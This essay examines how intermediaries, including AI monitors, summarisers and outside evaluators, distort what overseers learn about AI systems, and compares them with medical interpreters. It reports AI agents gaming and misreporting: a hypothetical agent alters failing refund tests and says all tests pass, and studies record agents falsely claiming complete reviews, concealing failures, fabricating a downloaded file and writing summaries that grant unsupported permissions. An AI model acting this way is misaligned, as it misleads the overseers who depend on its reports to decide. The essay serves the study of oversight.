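# How intermediaries distort what overseers learn about AI systems

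## Who stands between an AI system and its overseer

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and can correct it, stop it or refuse to use it. Law and company policy both rely on this oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to monitor them, interpret their output and override it.

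The overseer is the person or body that judges an AI system's behaviour and can act on that judgement, such as an engineer who approves software changes, a company's board or a regulator. Often the overseer never sees the behaviour directly. Instead, an intermediary, which may be a person, an organisation or another AI model, observes it and reports back. Because the overseer relies on this report, anything the intermediary leaves out, tones down or gets wrong affects the decision.

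### Why overseers do not read the original

The original is the material the intermediary works from, such as a transcript of everything a system did, a body of code, a risk score or a recording of a model's internal activity. It is often too long to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run of an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line and works through many steps without a person directing each one. The agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up. It made about 554 tool calls and handed parts of the work to 79 helper agents, called sub-agents. Together they produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 89% of those came from the sub-agents. By the usual rule of thumb, this is nearly ten million words, or about sixteen weeks of full-time reading.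 A final score would take a second to read but would leave out the abandoned strategies, the recoveries and any attempts to game the evaluation.

The companies that build these systems have the same problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one produced, and that people were still reading the code about a model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for an expert to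 follow. The legal analysis *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even one person responsible for a single agent may already be unable to keep up.

Overseers may also lack the expertise to judge an agent's work. In the *Transect* run, the agent wrote up a study of ways to detect, without labelled data, the kinds of change in incoming data that make a particular type of classifier less accurate. A board member with a free afternoon could judge that study no better from a two-page extract than from the full transcript. The same is true of a mathematical proof or a security flaw. Specialists have this problem too when they work slightly outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Using the agent may not close the gap. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin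 in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

Some originals are not in words. A neural network computes with long lists of numbers, and no one can tell why the model gave one answer and not another by reading them. Bodkin and colleagues propose oral examinations in which AI researchers must explain their own work to an auditor, but they excuse the researchers from explaining the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry could. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. That text is readable, but it does not always reflect what drove the action.

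Sometimes the overseer is able to read the original but is not allowed to. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company withholds some safety information from the public because it would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing power and training.

### The chain from system to decision

These parts form a chain: system, original, intermediary, overseer, decision. An arrangement from November 2026 is an example. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that are to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The systems are a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of which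 the company uses only internally. The original consists of raw chains of thought, a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations (tests for behaviour such as deception) and a large number of transcripts. Transluce's staff have six weeks with this material before writing a report.

A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the report's complete findings. The public receives a version without any results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request the redaction of other non-public information. Transluce, the intermediary, will therefore give two overseers different accounts of the same findings. It may tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

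Real chains also tend to have more than five links. OpenAI's evaluations are accounts of how its models behave, and Transluce will report on those accounts. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. If information is lost at an early link, nobody further along can recover it without returning to the original.

### Kinds of intermediary

The oldest kind of intermediary is the specialist who relays a score. In the Dutch police, for instance, intelligence officers have used a crime-prediction algorithm's output to advise patrol officers where to go. The patrol officers act on that advice and seldom on the output itself.

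Companies report on their own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 opens with a summary that rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the previous month, gives the reasons for dropping "very", but it runs to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Few readers of the summary will read it, and those who do still cannot see the underlying data. Without the data, readers can miss small errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to non-public material when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the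 survey was weak evidence in any case. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it did so because of other evidence.

METR is an outside evaluator, an intermediary that a company lets in so that others need not take the company's word. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An overseer who had only Anthropic's account would not have known that informed readers could disagree about this. But METR passes on only part of what it sees. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions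 freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

AI models now do much of the reading for overseers. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system in which the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the actions and reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents after each session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. A session that the model passes over may never reach a human reader. Other tools condense a run. Transect, software built by Pilditch and colleagues, uses language models to divide a transcript into phases and label each one, with links back to the source so that a reviewer can check. The labels need checking because, for example, one component classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did.

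A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output, and a common example is automated code review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a post in which Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describes how far the company has gone in adopting AI, with automatic reviews among its safeguards and people managing by exception. In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. The judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and so depends on the debaters to bring up whatever matters.

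The newest kind of intermediary is the trained reporter, a model or part of a model that developers train to answer questions about what another model did, the information it holds or what it computes. Researchers have trained language models to take in a second model's internal activity, which consists of lists of numbers, and answer questions about it in English. Even in principle, the overseer can't read these numbers except through some other tool that also needs interpreting.

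### Scalable oversight

Critics, debaters and trained reporters come from a research field called scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. One definition of the field, which Bodkin and colleagues trace to 2016, concerns how to make good use of limited human attention when training a model. A later one, from 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) replaces the human in the definition with a weaker system that reliably supervises a stronger one, which lets researchers run experiments with a small model as the overseer. Most of the field's proposals insert an intermediary between the overseer and the AI system. In recursive reward modelling, for example, people train a model to judge outputs as they would, and that model then helps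 them judge the outputs of a more capable one.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such a protocol in production. Companies do use AI to read what other AI systems produce, as the OpenAI examples show, so they have adopted the practice before the methods that researchers have studied. *Law at the Speed of AI* cautions that a monitoring agent is open to the same risks as the agents it monitors, and that monitoring identifies a problem without preventing it.

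### The comparison with interpreters

People relied on intermediaries they could not check long before AI systems existed. When a doctor who speaks only English sees a patient who speaks only Spanish, they need an interpreter, who may be a trained professional, a nurse, or the patient's twelve-year-old daughter. Researchers call children in this role language brokers. The doctor hears fluent English but cannot tell whether it matches what the patient said. If the interpreter leaves out a symptom, the conversation continues smoothly and the doctor prescribes without knowing about it. An overseer with a summary of a 13-million-token transcript is in much the same position.

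The research on interpreters is useful because researchers checked the interpreting for accuracy. They recorded consultations, had bilingual readers compare the original and interpreted speech line by line, and found many errors, some with medical consequences. They could also observe who made which changes and under what pressure. Comparable research on AI intermediaries is new.

The comparison with interpreters is imperfect, and several of the differences favour the machine. A model can read the same transcript again with no memory of the first time, which an interpreter cannot do with a consultation. Transect can therefore run one judge model repeatedly over a transcript, or use several different models, and record where the answers diverge. (Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement does not make a label correct, and that checking this requires a comparison with an expert's validated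 judgement.) *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) found that models left out a good deal when they reviewed long recordings and papers, but that 99.7% of the missing content appeared when the same models transcribed the same sources. The models had been able to take in that content, but left it out when writing the reviews. Developers who know this can change the procedure or retrain the model, and every copy then changes at once. But copies also share their faults, so a company that runs one summarising model ten thousand times gets the same habits every time, without the variety a hospital gets from twenty interpreters.

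An AI intermediary also has to compress. A doctor can reasonably ask an interpreter to translate everything that is said, but no one wants to read all of a ten-million-word run, so leaving something out is not in itself an error.

The last difference is that a model can be both the subject of an account and its author, which has no good parallel in the clinic. Coding agents routinely summarize their own work, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, which covers Claude models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the redaction of an incident; Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. This is somewhat encouraging,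 but a model trying to mislead its overseers could also write a frank-sounding review, and findings about hospital interpreters give little help in distinguishing such a review from an honest one.

### An example: two altered tests

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to rewrite the code that calculates its refunds. The project has forty tests, short programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the answer the programmers expect. After the rewrite, two tests fail. One checks that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid, and the other checks that the shop cannot refund the same order twice. The agent tries several times to fix the code, then changes the expected answers in both tests to whatever the new code produces. It runs the tests again, closes the job, and tells the engineering manager that all forty tests pass.

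The message is true of the last run. The two edits appear hundreds of pages into the transcript, and the test file is in the list of changed files. The manager, who is the overseer here, reads the agent's message, or perhaps a second model's one-paragraph summary of the transcript, and decides whether to release the software.

The case is invented, and agents do not usually behave this badly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an experiment with four coding agents, found some false claims of completion, but no case in which an agent's version passed its tests but failed the project's original ones. However, the edit would realistically attract no attention. The agents in that experiment edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, because the tasks called for new tests. In the public code that *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined, 23% of agents' commits (saved sets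 of changes) added or modified tests, compared with 13% of other commits.

An honest pass should also give the manager little comfort. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages and checked each stage with tests the agents could not see. When an agent's own tests all passed at the end of a stage, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Yet experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite.

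## What a faithful account would preserve

The coding agent's message to the manager was true, but a manager who relied on it could still have released code that refunds customers too much. Checking whether each sentence is true is therefore a poor way to judge an account. The message lacked fidelity, a term whose oldest definition comes from the interpreting profession.

### The conduit model

According to the conduit model, an interpreter should carry a message from one language into another without adding or removing anything. *Conduit model*, a glossary entry from NAATI, the Australian body that accredits interpreters, cites a critic who calls this a mechanistic metaphor because it gives the interpreter no thinking to do. Wadensjö (1995) reports in *Dialogue Interpreting and the Distribution of Responsibility* that interpreters, their instructors and their employers nevertheless compare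 the job to a copying machine or a telephone. Under this model, the interpreter takes every second turn in a conversation, repeating the previous turn in the other language.

Wadensjö, herself a state-authorised interpreter, checked this picture against recordings. *Wadensjö, Cecilia*, a review of her doctoral thesis (Dam and Schjoldager, 1994), describes the material as 20 real medical and legal encounters in Swedish and Russian, with five interpreters. Wadensjö sorted what the interpreters said by how it related to what the speakers had just said. A close rendition has the same content as the original in roughly the same style, and is the only class the conduit model allows. An expanded rendition contains more than the original, often to clarify a remark or connect it to the rest of the talk. A reduced rendition contains less, because the interpreter forgot part of the original, wanted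 to save time or thought the omitted part unimportant. Some renditions both add and drop material, which shifts the emphasis.

In a summarised rendition, the interpreter gives the gist of one or more remarks, sometimes as a quotation nobody said. In a zero rendition, the interpreter passes on nothing, for instance when a speaker mutters something off the record. Interpreters also add remarks of their own. *Neutrality in Translation and Interpretation* describes a sign-language interpreter who interrupted a college class to ask the students to speak one at a time.

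In one of Wadensjö's recordings, an officer at a Swedish police station interviews Alisa, a Russian-speaking obstetrician who has applied for a residence permit, and types the report on which the decision will be based. Alisa says she would have to retrain, and the interpreter, Ilona, gives the equivalent Swedish phrase. The phrase suggests an entirely different profession to the officer, so he asks whether she means learning Swedish or taking a refresher course. Without putting the question to Alisa, Ilona tells him that the phrase was her own mistake and that this was just what Alisa had in mind.

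Under the conduit model, Ilona was wrong to answer for Alisa, but the misunderstanding began when she passed on Alisa's remark almost word for word and the officer took it to mean something else. Her answer was probably right, since Alisa had already said she didn't know Swedish. But because Ilona answered for her, Alisa never heard a question about her own plans and could not correct the answer. Wadensjö holds that interpreters always both relay what people say and coordinate the conversation, and that coordinating is part of the work even when the official code leaves it out. In her 1998 book, she argues that interpreters cannot always keep to the role of a non-participant.

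### How researchers measure interpreters' errors

Most research on medical interpreting still measures interpreters against the conduit model. Researchers compare recorded speech with the interpreter's version and count words the interpreter omitted, added or replaced, opinions the interpreter inserted, and "false fluency", the use of a wrong or made-up term. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* gives the example of an interpreter who said "ear-o" instead of *oreja*, the Spanish word for ear. Raters, often doctors, then judge which errors could have affected the patient's care.

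The paediatrician Glenn Flores led two of the best-known studies. In 2003 he and his colleagues counted 396 errors in 13 paediatric visits and judged that 63% had possible clinical consequences. In 2012 they counted 1,884 errors in 57 visits to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts and judged that 18% had possible clinical consequences. The share was 22% for untrained interpreters, such as relatives and passing staff, and 20% when there was no interpreter, so on this measure an untrained interpreter was no better than none. It was 12% for professionals, and only 2% for professionals with at least 100 hours of training. Flores also reported in Physician's Weekly that the well-trained group made fewer errors overall, with a median of 12 compared with 33 for other professionals. One of the consequential errors was confusing tablespoons with teaspoons of medicine.

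*The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, which reports a figure of about 50% from its own emergency department, attributes the difference between 63% and 18% to the kinds of untrained people who happened to interpret in each study. That can explain only part of the difference, because the professionals' share fell just as steeply. *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care* (Jackson, Nguyen and Hu, 2011) gives the 2003 figures as 53% for trained interpreters and 77% for untrained ones. The 2012 figures were 12% and 22%. Better training doesn't explain the fall either, since even the professionals with less than 100 hours of training were at 12% in the later study.

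The number of errors per visit hardly changed, from about 30 in 2003 to 33 in 2012, but the number that raters thought could matter fell from roughly 19 to 6. Either mistakes mattered less in the later study's conversations, or the raters set a higher bar for "possible consequence", or both. The earlier study covered only 13 visits, so a few bad ones could also have raised its figure.

Other research suggests that the share of errors counted as clinically significant depends heavily on the threshold. In *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015) replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a four-point scale. They found 27 errors per visit, close to Flores's numbers, but rated only 7.1% of them as moderately or highly significant. The share would have been higher if they had included mildly significant errors.

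The stakes of the conversation matter too. Pham and colleagues studied ten family meetings in intensive-care units, where certified interpreters helped doctors talk to relatives about patients who might die. Kleinpell's *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* (2008) reports that interpreters altered 322 of 583 passages, or 55%. Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008), a post on a palliative care blog, reports that the raters judged 77% of the alterations potentially significant. In one meeting a doctor spoke of "a very rapidly progressing cancer", and the interpreter told the family that the doctor didn't know "because it starts gradually". The post warns, fairly, that the sample was small and the coding partly subjective. The overall rate does seem to hold up, though. *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical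 Care Family Meetings* (Sinow, Corso and colleagues, 2017) found that interpreters altered 56% of utterances in similar meetings about children, and altered long utterances more often than short ones.

Jackson and colleagues chose the opposite circumstances. They recorded 38 routine visits in which patients discussed familiar conditions with doctors they already knew, through trained interpreters on the hospital's staff. The interpreters altered 31% of utterances, but only 5% of all utterances contained a clinically significant change.

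| Study | Setting | Frequency of errors | Share of errors judged to matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flores and colleagues, 2003 | 13 paediatric visits | About 30 per visit | 63% |
| Pham and colleagues, 2008 | 10 intensive-care meetings | 55% of passages | 77% |
| Jackson and colleagues | 38 routine visits | 31% of utterances | About 16% |
| Flores and colleagues, 2012 | 57 emergency visits | About 33 per visit | 18% |
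| Nápoles and colleagues | 32 primary-care visits | 27 per visit | 7% (moderate or high) |

Some of the changes helped, though under the conduit model they are errors like any other. In the intensive-care meetings, raters judged that 7% of alterations served the goals of the meeting, such as sharing accurate information and finding out what the patient would want. In routine care, about a fifth of the significant changes were helpful, mostly because the interpreter added practical details such as where to find the laboratory.

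### Judging an account by the decision

The raters in these studies had to ask what the doctor or the family was trying to decide, because they could not tell harmful changes from helpful or trivial ones from the words alone. Fidelity can likewise be defined as the extent to which an account preserves what the overseer would need from the original to decide well.

The argument for this definition assumes that overseers ask for accounts because they have a decision to make. The engineering manager must decide whether to release the software, and a regulator whether to allow a product. People also keep records without a specific decision in mind, in case a question comes up later, and an account written for unknown future decisions has to preserve more.

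How closely an account follows the original wording is a poor guide to how well the overseer can decide. The interpreters in Jackson's study changed nearly a third of what people said, usually without clinical effect. In one of the visits that Nápoles and colleagues recorded, a doctor said the patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Only one number changed, but a patient following the interpreter's version could take as much as six grams of the drug a day. In the police station, the officer misunderstood a rendition that followed the original wording very closely.

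The remaining premise is that nobody can condense a transcript of several hundred pages without choosing what to keep, and the choice needs some standard. Keeping a tenth of every part would treat routine file listings the same as the line in which an agent rewrites a failed test. The intermediary can't judge which of those to keep from their length or wording, but can judge it from the decision the manager has to make.

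The definition can be applied by comparing two overseers with the same aims. One has only the account, and the other has the original and the time and skill to make full use of it. The account is faithful to the extent that the first overseer's decisions can serve those aims as well as the second's, regardless of what the intermediary would prefer.

A serious objection is that this lets the intermediary decide what matters. To leave out what is irrelevant, the intermediary must judge what is relevant, and the overseer won't see what was left out. Interpreters in dementia assessments have this problem. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?* describes a clinician who asked a patient, from a questionnaire on anxiety and depression, "Have you lost interest in your looks?" The interpreter turned the question into a statement that the patient no longer cared about their looks, and the patient answered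 "No". Changes like this sometimes made the conversation easier, but they often interfered with the assessment. An interpreter who tidies up a confused answer may hide the symptom the clinician is looking for, so good intentions don't help much unless the interpreter knows what the test measures.

Part of the reply is that the definition is meant for grading accounts, which is done by someone who has the original, as Pham's raters did. It isn't an instruction to the intermediary to use discretion. A hospital can require its interpreters to translate everything, because they may misjudge what matters, and still grade their mistakes by the effect on care. Overseers can also settle some of the choices beforehand. Pallimed reports that Pham and colleagues recommend meeting the interpreter before a family conference to agree on the topics, the terminology and whether the interpreter should translate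 strictly or also explain cultural differences. Similarly, a software company could require every summary of an agent's work to list each test whose expected answer changed, whether or not the summariser thinks the change is important.

This only partly meets the objection. The manager can write rules for the kinds of trouble someone has thought of. For the rest, the manager depends on the intermediary's judgment of what is important, however fidelity is defined.

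### Why a shorter account can still help

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a ceiling on what an account can contain. If the intermediary works only from the original, then the account cannot hold more information about the system than the original did. In symbols, let *X* be what the system did, *Y* the original and *Z* the account. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

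where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Translating, condensing or rewording the original can preserve the information in it or lose some, but cannot create any. This holds however capable the intermediary is.

Intermediaries sometimes seem to break this rule because they have another source. In one of the visits that Jackson and colleagues recorded, a doctor recommended a second cataract operation. The interpreter translated the recommendation word for word, then added in English that the problem was funding. The interpreter had been with the patient at an earlier appointment, where staff suggested asking a social worker about insurance. The raters counted the addition as helpful. The doctor learned something that neither speaker had said in the consultation, but the theorem still holds because the information came from the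 earlier appointment. A trained reporter can likewise add general knowledge about AI models to what it reads from a particular one, though the overseer may then mistake a guess based on that knowledge for something read from the model.

An overseer with unlimited time and expertise should always prefer the original, because they could ignore whatever was useless. Real overseers, like intermediaries, lose information when they read. A manager with one free hour and several hundred pages of transcript will skim, and will probably miss two small edits to a test file. An intermediary that has gone through every page can give that manager more usable information in three sentences than an hour with the transcript would. Comparing the account with a full reading of the original shows how much the intermediary lost. Even if it lost a lot, the intermediary may still have been worth having, which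 depends on how the account compares with the reading the overseer would have managed.

A short account may also preserve everything relevant to a particular question. Suppose the manager wants to know only whether the agent changed the expected answer of a test that had failed. A correct "yes" is as informative about that as the whole transcript. But the manager learns nothing about it from "all forty tests pass" if the agent would send that message whether or not it had changed the answer.

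### Four accounts of the altered tests

The definition can be tried out on the refund code. With the whole transcript and time to study it, the manager would hold the release back until somebody had checked the code against the two original tests. Here are four accounts that an intermediary might give:

- "After the rewrite, two tests failed: the one that limits a refund to what the customer paid, and the one that prevents a second refund on the same order. The agent couldn't fix the code, so it changed the expected answers. All forty tests now pass."
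- "All forty tests pass."
- "The agent updated two tests to match the new refund code. All forty tests pass."
- "Do not release this version."

The long account is the faithful one. It is what Wadensjö calls a summarised rendition, and it leaves out nearly everything in the transcript, including each of the agent's attempts at a repair. The omitted details would not change the decision about the release, but they might well change a different decision, such as whether to keep using this agent. The same three sentences would be less faithful for that purpose, because the manager would also want to know how the agent had reasoned about the tests and whether it had done such a thing before.

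The message "all forty tests pass" is an example of filtering, which means leaving out parts of the original. Suppose that agents alter failed tests in one rewrite out of ten, that releasing such a rewrite costs the shop €100,000, and that holding any release for a check costs €5,000 and always catches the problem. A manager who receives faithful accounts holds back only the bad rewrites, at an average cost of €500 per rewrite. A manager who always hears "all forty tests pass" and knows how little it means does best to check every release, at €5,000 each. A manager who believes the message releases everything and loses an average of €10,000 per rewrite. Of that loss, €4,500 comes from the missing information and €5,000 from the misplaced trust, so this manager would have done better to get no report and check every release.

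The account in which the agent "updated" two tests is an example of softening, because it includes the change but makes it sound less serious. Such edits are routine, and a manager reading this account would not learn that the two tests had failed or that they guarded against overpaying customers. The account is still partly faithful, since a careful manager could ask which tests were updated, a question that "all forty tests pass" would not prompt.

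"Do not release this version" leads to the right decision, so it would fully meet a standard based only on outcomes. But the intermediary has replaced the facts with its own judgement, which is substitution, and the manager has nothing to base a decision on. Releasing the code might be reasonable if the manager planned to run it only on a demonstration site, where no real money changes hands, but the manager cannot tell from the message whether the reason for holding it back applies there.

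## Filtering: what the intermediary leaves out

Every summary must leave something out, so filtering is not a fault in itself. It is harmful, rather than legitimate selection, if the overseer would have made a different decision after seeing the missing material, as the engineering manager would have after learning of the agent's two edits.

The test has to cover everything the intermediary left out as a whole, because facts that are trivial individually can matter in bulk. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A summary can safely omit one such request, because a reviewer would do nothing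 about it, but the reviewer would want to know about ten thousand of them.

Intermediaries can also leave out facts about their own work. The significance of a list of three defects in a codebase depends on whether the intermediary read all of the code or half of it.

### Cancer consultations

Some of the most serious omissions by human intermediaries occurred in Australian cancer clinics. Researchers recorded 78 patients' first two consultations after they learned that their disease was incurable. Of these patients, 47 were immigrants, some of whom spoke through interpreters. In the interpreted consultations, 50% of doctors' statements about prognosis, the likely course of the disease, and 59% of patients' and families' were either left uninterpreted or not interpreted equivalently.

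These figures combine omissions with changes of meaning, so they give only an upper limit on what interpreters left out. They are close to the 55% of passages that interpreters altered in Pham's intensive-care meetings. Nobody tested whether the patients would have chosen differently with a full account. But prognosis is directly relevant to decisions such as whether to accept more chemotherapy, so these omissions are more likely to matter than most.

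*Grappling with cultural differences* (2011), which covers the same group of patients, examined cues, meaning patients' hints of a worry or a wish to know more. Interpreters failed to pass on 20% of them. The doctor cannot follow up these missing cues and has no reason to suspect they existed. The doctors also ignored or delayed answering 13% of immigrants' cues, compared with 5% for Anglo-Australian patients, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

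Doctors also left out some of the information that patients missed. They spoke 1,443 words to patients with interpreters, compared with 2,246 to Anglo-Australian patients, and spent a smaller share of the time summarising and informing. A count of interpreting errors doesn't include these omissions.

### Why intermediaries leave things out

The recordings show what was not passed on, but not why. Everyone in an interpreted consultation is under pressure to be brief, because each remark takes twice as long. An interpreter may also think a remark is irrelevant, fail to understand it, or not want to tell a family that a relative is dying. AI intermediaries leave things out for similar reasons, and researchers can study these reasons more closely because they can read the AI's instructions and repeat the task.

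Length limits are the simplest cause of omission. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that reduces every action of an AI agent to two lines. A language model writes about ten words on what the agent did and about ten more on why. Under its instructions, it must mention failures but must not name files or software libraries, or repeat the content of successful output. For example, printing lines 360 to 380 of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file". The tool then groups similar actions and points a reviewer to those that one agent performs unusually often.

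For that purpose, leaving out the detail is legitimate selection. In one test, the tool had to find cases of coding agents looking through a project's stored history, where they could find the solution to their task. On average, the first such case was about third in the tool's suggested reading order when it worked from the summaries, and 31st when it worked from the raw text. Reviewers can also click through to the original action. But under the rule about output, someone who had only the two lines would learn that an agent had looked through the history, not that the solution was there. They would also read a motive that the summariser had inferred.

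Poor guesses about relevance are harder to fix than excessive length. An intermediary must judge what the overseer needs and already knows, and AI agents often misjudge both. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight models carry out research and business projects for a scripted client who saw only their replies. One agent wrote that its results matched the known weakness of "R07", a paper's number in an index the client had never seen. Another model, acting as the client, judged 54% of 480 replies unusable, mostly because of gaps like this. For some of the replies, the researchers also gave this model the full record of the work, and it found an average of 0.68 key results missing per reply.

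Jiang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the agents that the client had seen only the earlier messages did not measurably change the share of unusable replies. Telling them what a reply must contain, such as the result and a definition of every unfamiliar name, reduced that share from 52% to 43% and the average number of missing results per reply from 0.68 to 0.54.

An intermediary may also fail to understand what it sees. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case where an agent had taken the solution from the project's history, and asked whether anything looked suspicious. The model called the action "a routine investigation step". Once they described the trick, it recognised the problem immediately. A summariser that made the same mistake would have no reason to mention the action, even if it had room to.

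The remaining cause is pressure to avoid trouble. A person may leave out a failure because they fear blame. For a model, similar pressure could come from training, as Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. If the people or programs that grade a model's work see only its final report, they may score a report that admits gaps below one that claims to be complete, and so teach the model to leave the gaps out. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

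### Agents' reports on their own work

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents hide gaps. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. All the files fitted within the models' reading capacity. The researchers counted a file as read if one line unique to it appeared in what the agent had opened. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

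In 19.6% of those incomplete runs, the agent admitted the gap. In 27.5% it said nothing about the gap, and in 52.8% it falsely claimed to have read everything, which goes beyond filtering. Grok-4.6 said nothing in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs and made a false claim in 8. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent about the gap, but it made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. A test that checked only for false claims would have made Grok-4.6 look far more honest than it was.

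The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which makes it possible to see what the missing disclosure could cost.

| What the agent did | Share of planted defects missed |
| --- | --- |
| Read something from every file | 32% |
| Left files unread and kept silent | 42% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of them were reviewing mathematical proofs, where defects were hard to spot. Yet their reports were the safest to rely on, because readers would know the job was unfinished and could order another review, while readers of reports that didn't mention gaps would not know to do so. The rates should not be assumed to hold for other work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce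 the behaviour.

Agents also hide outright failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents simple tasks in which something went wrong, such as a failed download. All of the agents sometimes concealed the problem. One agent invented the contents of a file it could not download, saved them under the expected name and reported success.

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as faithful if the agent used a substitute source, or even a guess, and disclosed it. The paper also describes a monitor that looks for signs of a coming false report in a model's internal activity, then prompts the agent to check its own history. This reduced unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6%, so in those cases at least, the agent had the missing information and could use it when prompted.

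These are all constructed tests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined ordinary work, comparing agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The reports mentioned about one in eleven actions. Another model, given only the report, could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action.

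The figure of one in eleven exaggerates the problem, because most actions in a log are of no interest to the developer and the method matched each claim in a report to at most one action. "I updated the configuration files" would count as one edit even if there were six. Reports averaged fewer than four claims, while a typical session had dozens of actions. More worryingly, the share of actions reported was about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work. An agent that selected well would presumably write more about the sessions that went badly, unless it had failed to detect the problems.

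### Summaries an agent writes for its successor

Some accounts have no human reader. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job periodically summarizes its work and discards most of the history. Another agent, a fresh copy of the first, then continues from the summary and treats it as its own notes.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether such summaries misstate what the agent is allowed to do. Small open-weight models worked on invented office tasks, each with a ledger of permitted actions. On fresh tasks, 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's contained a restriction that the ledger did not support. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are lower bounds, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. Chu also read 60 of the flagged and unflagged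 cases without AI help, agreed with six of the seven that the AI readers had confirmed, and found twelve more.

An unsupported permission often begins with an omission, even though it looks like an addition. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The agent's summary included the approval, with a condition about a maintenance window, but left out the withdrawal. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. Of the 42 unsupported permissions in the main tests on new tasks, 18 followed a withdrawn approval.

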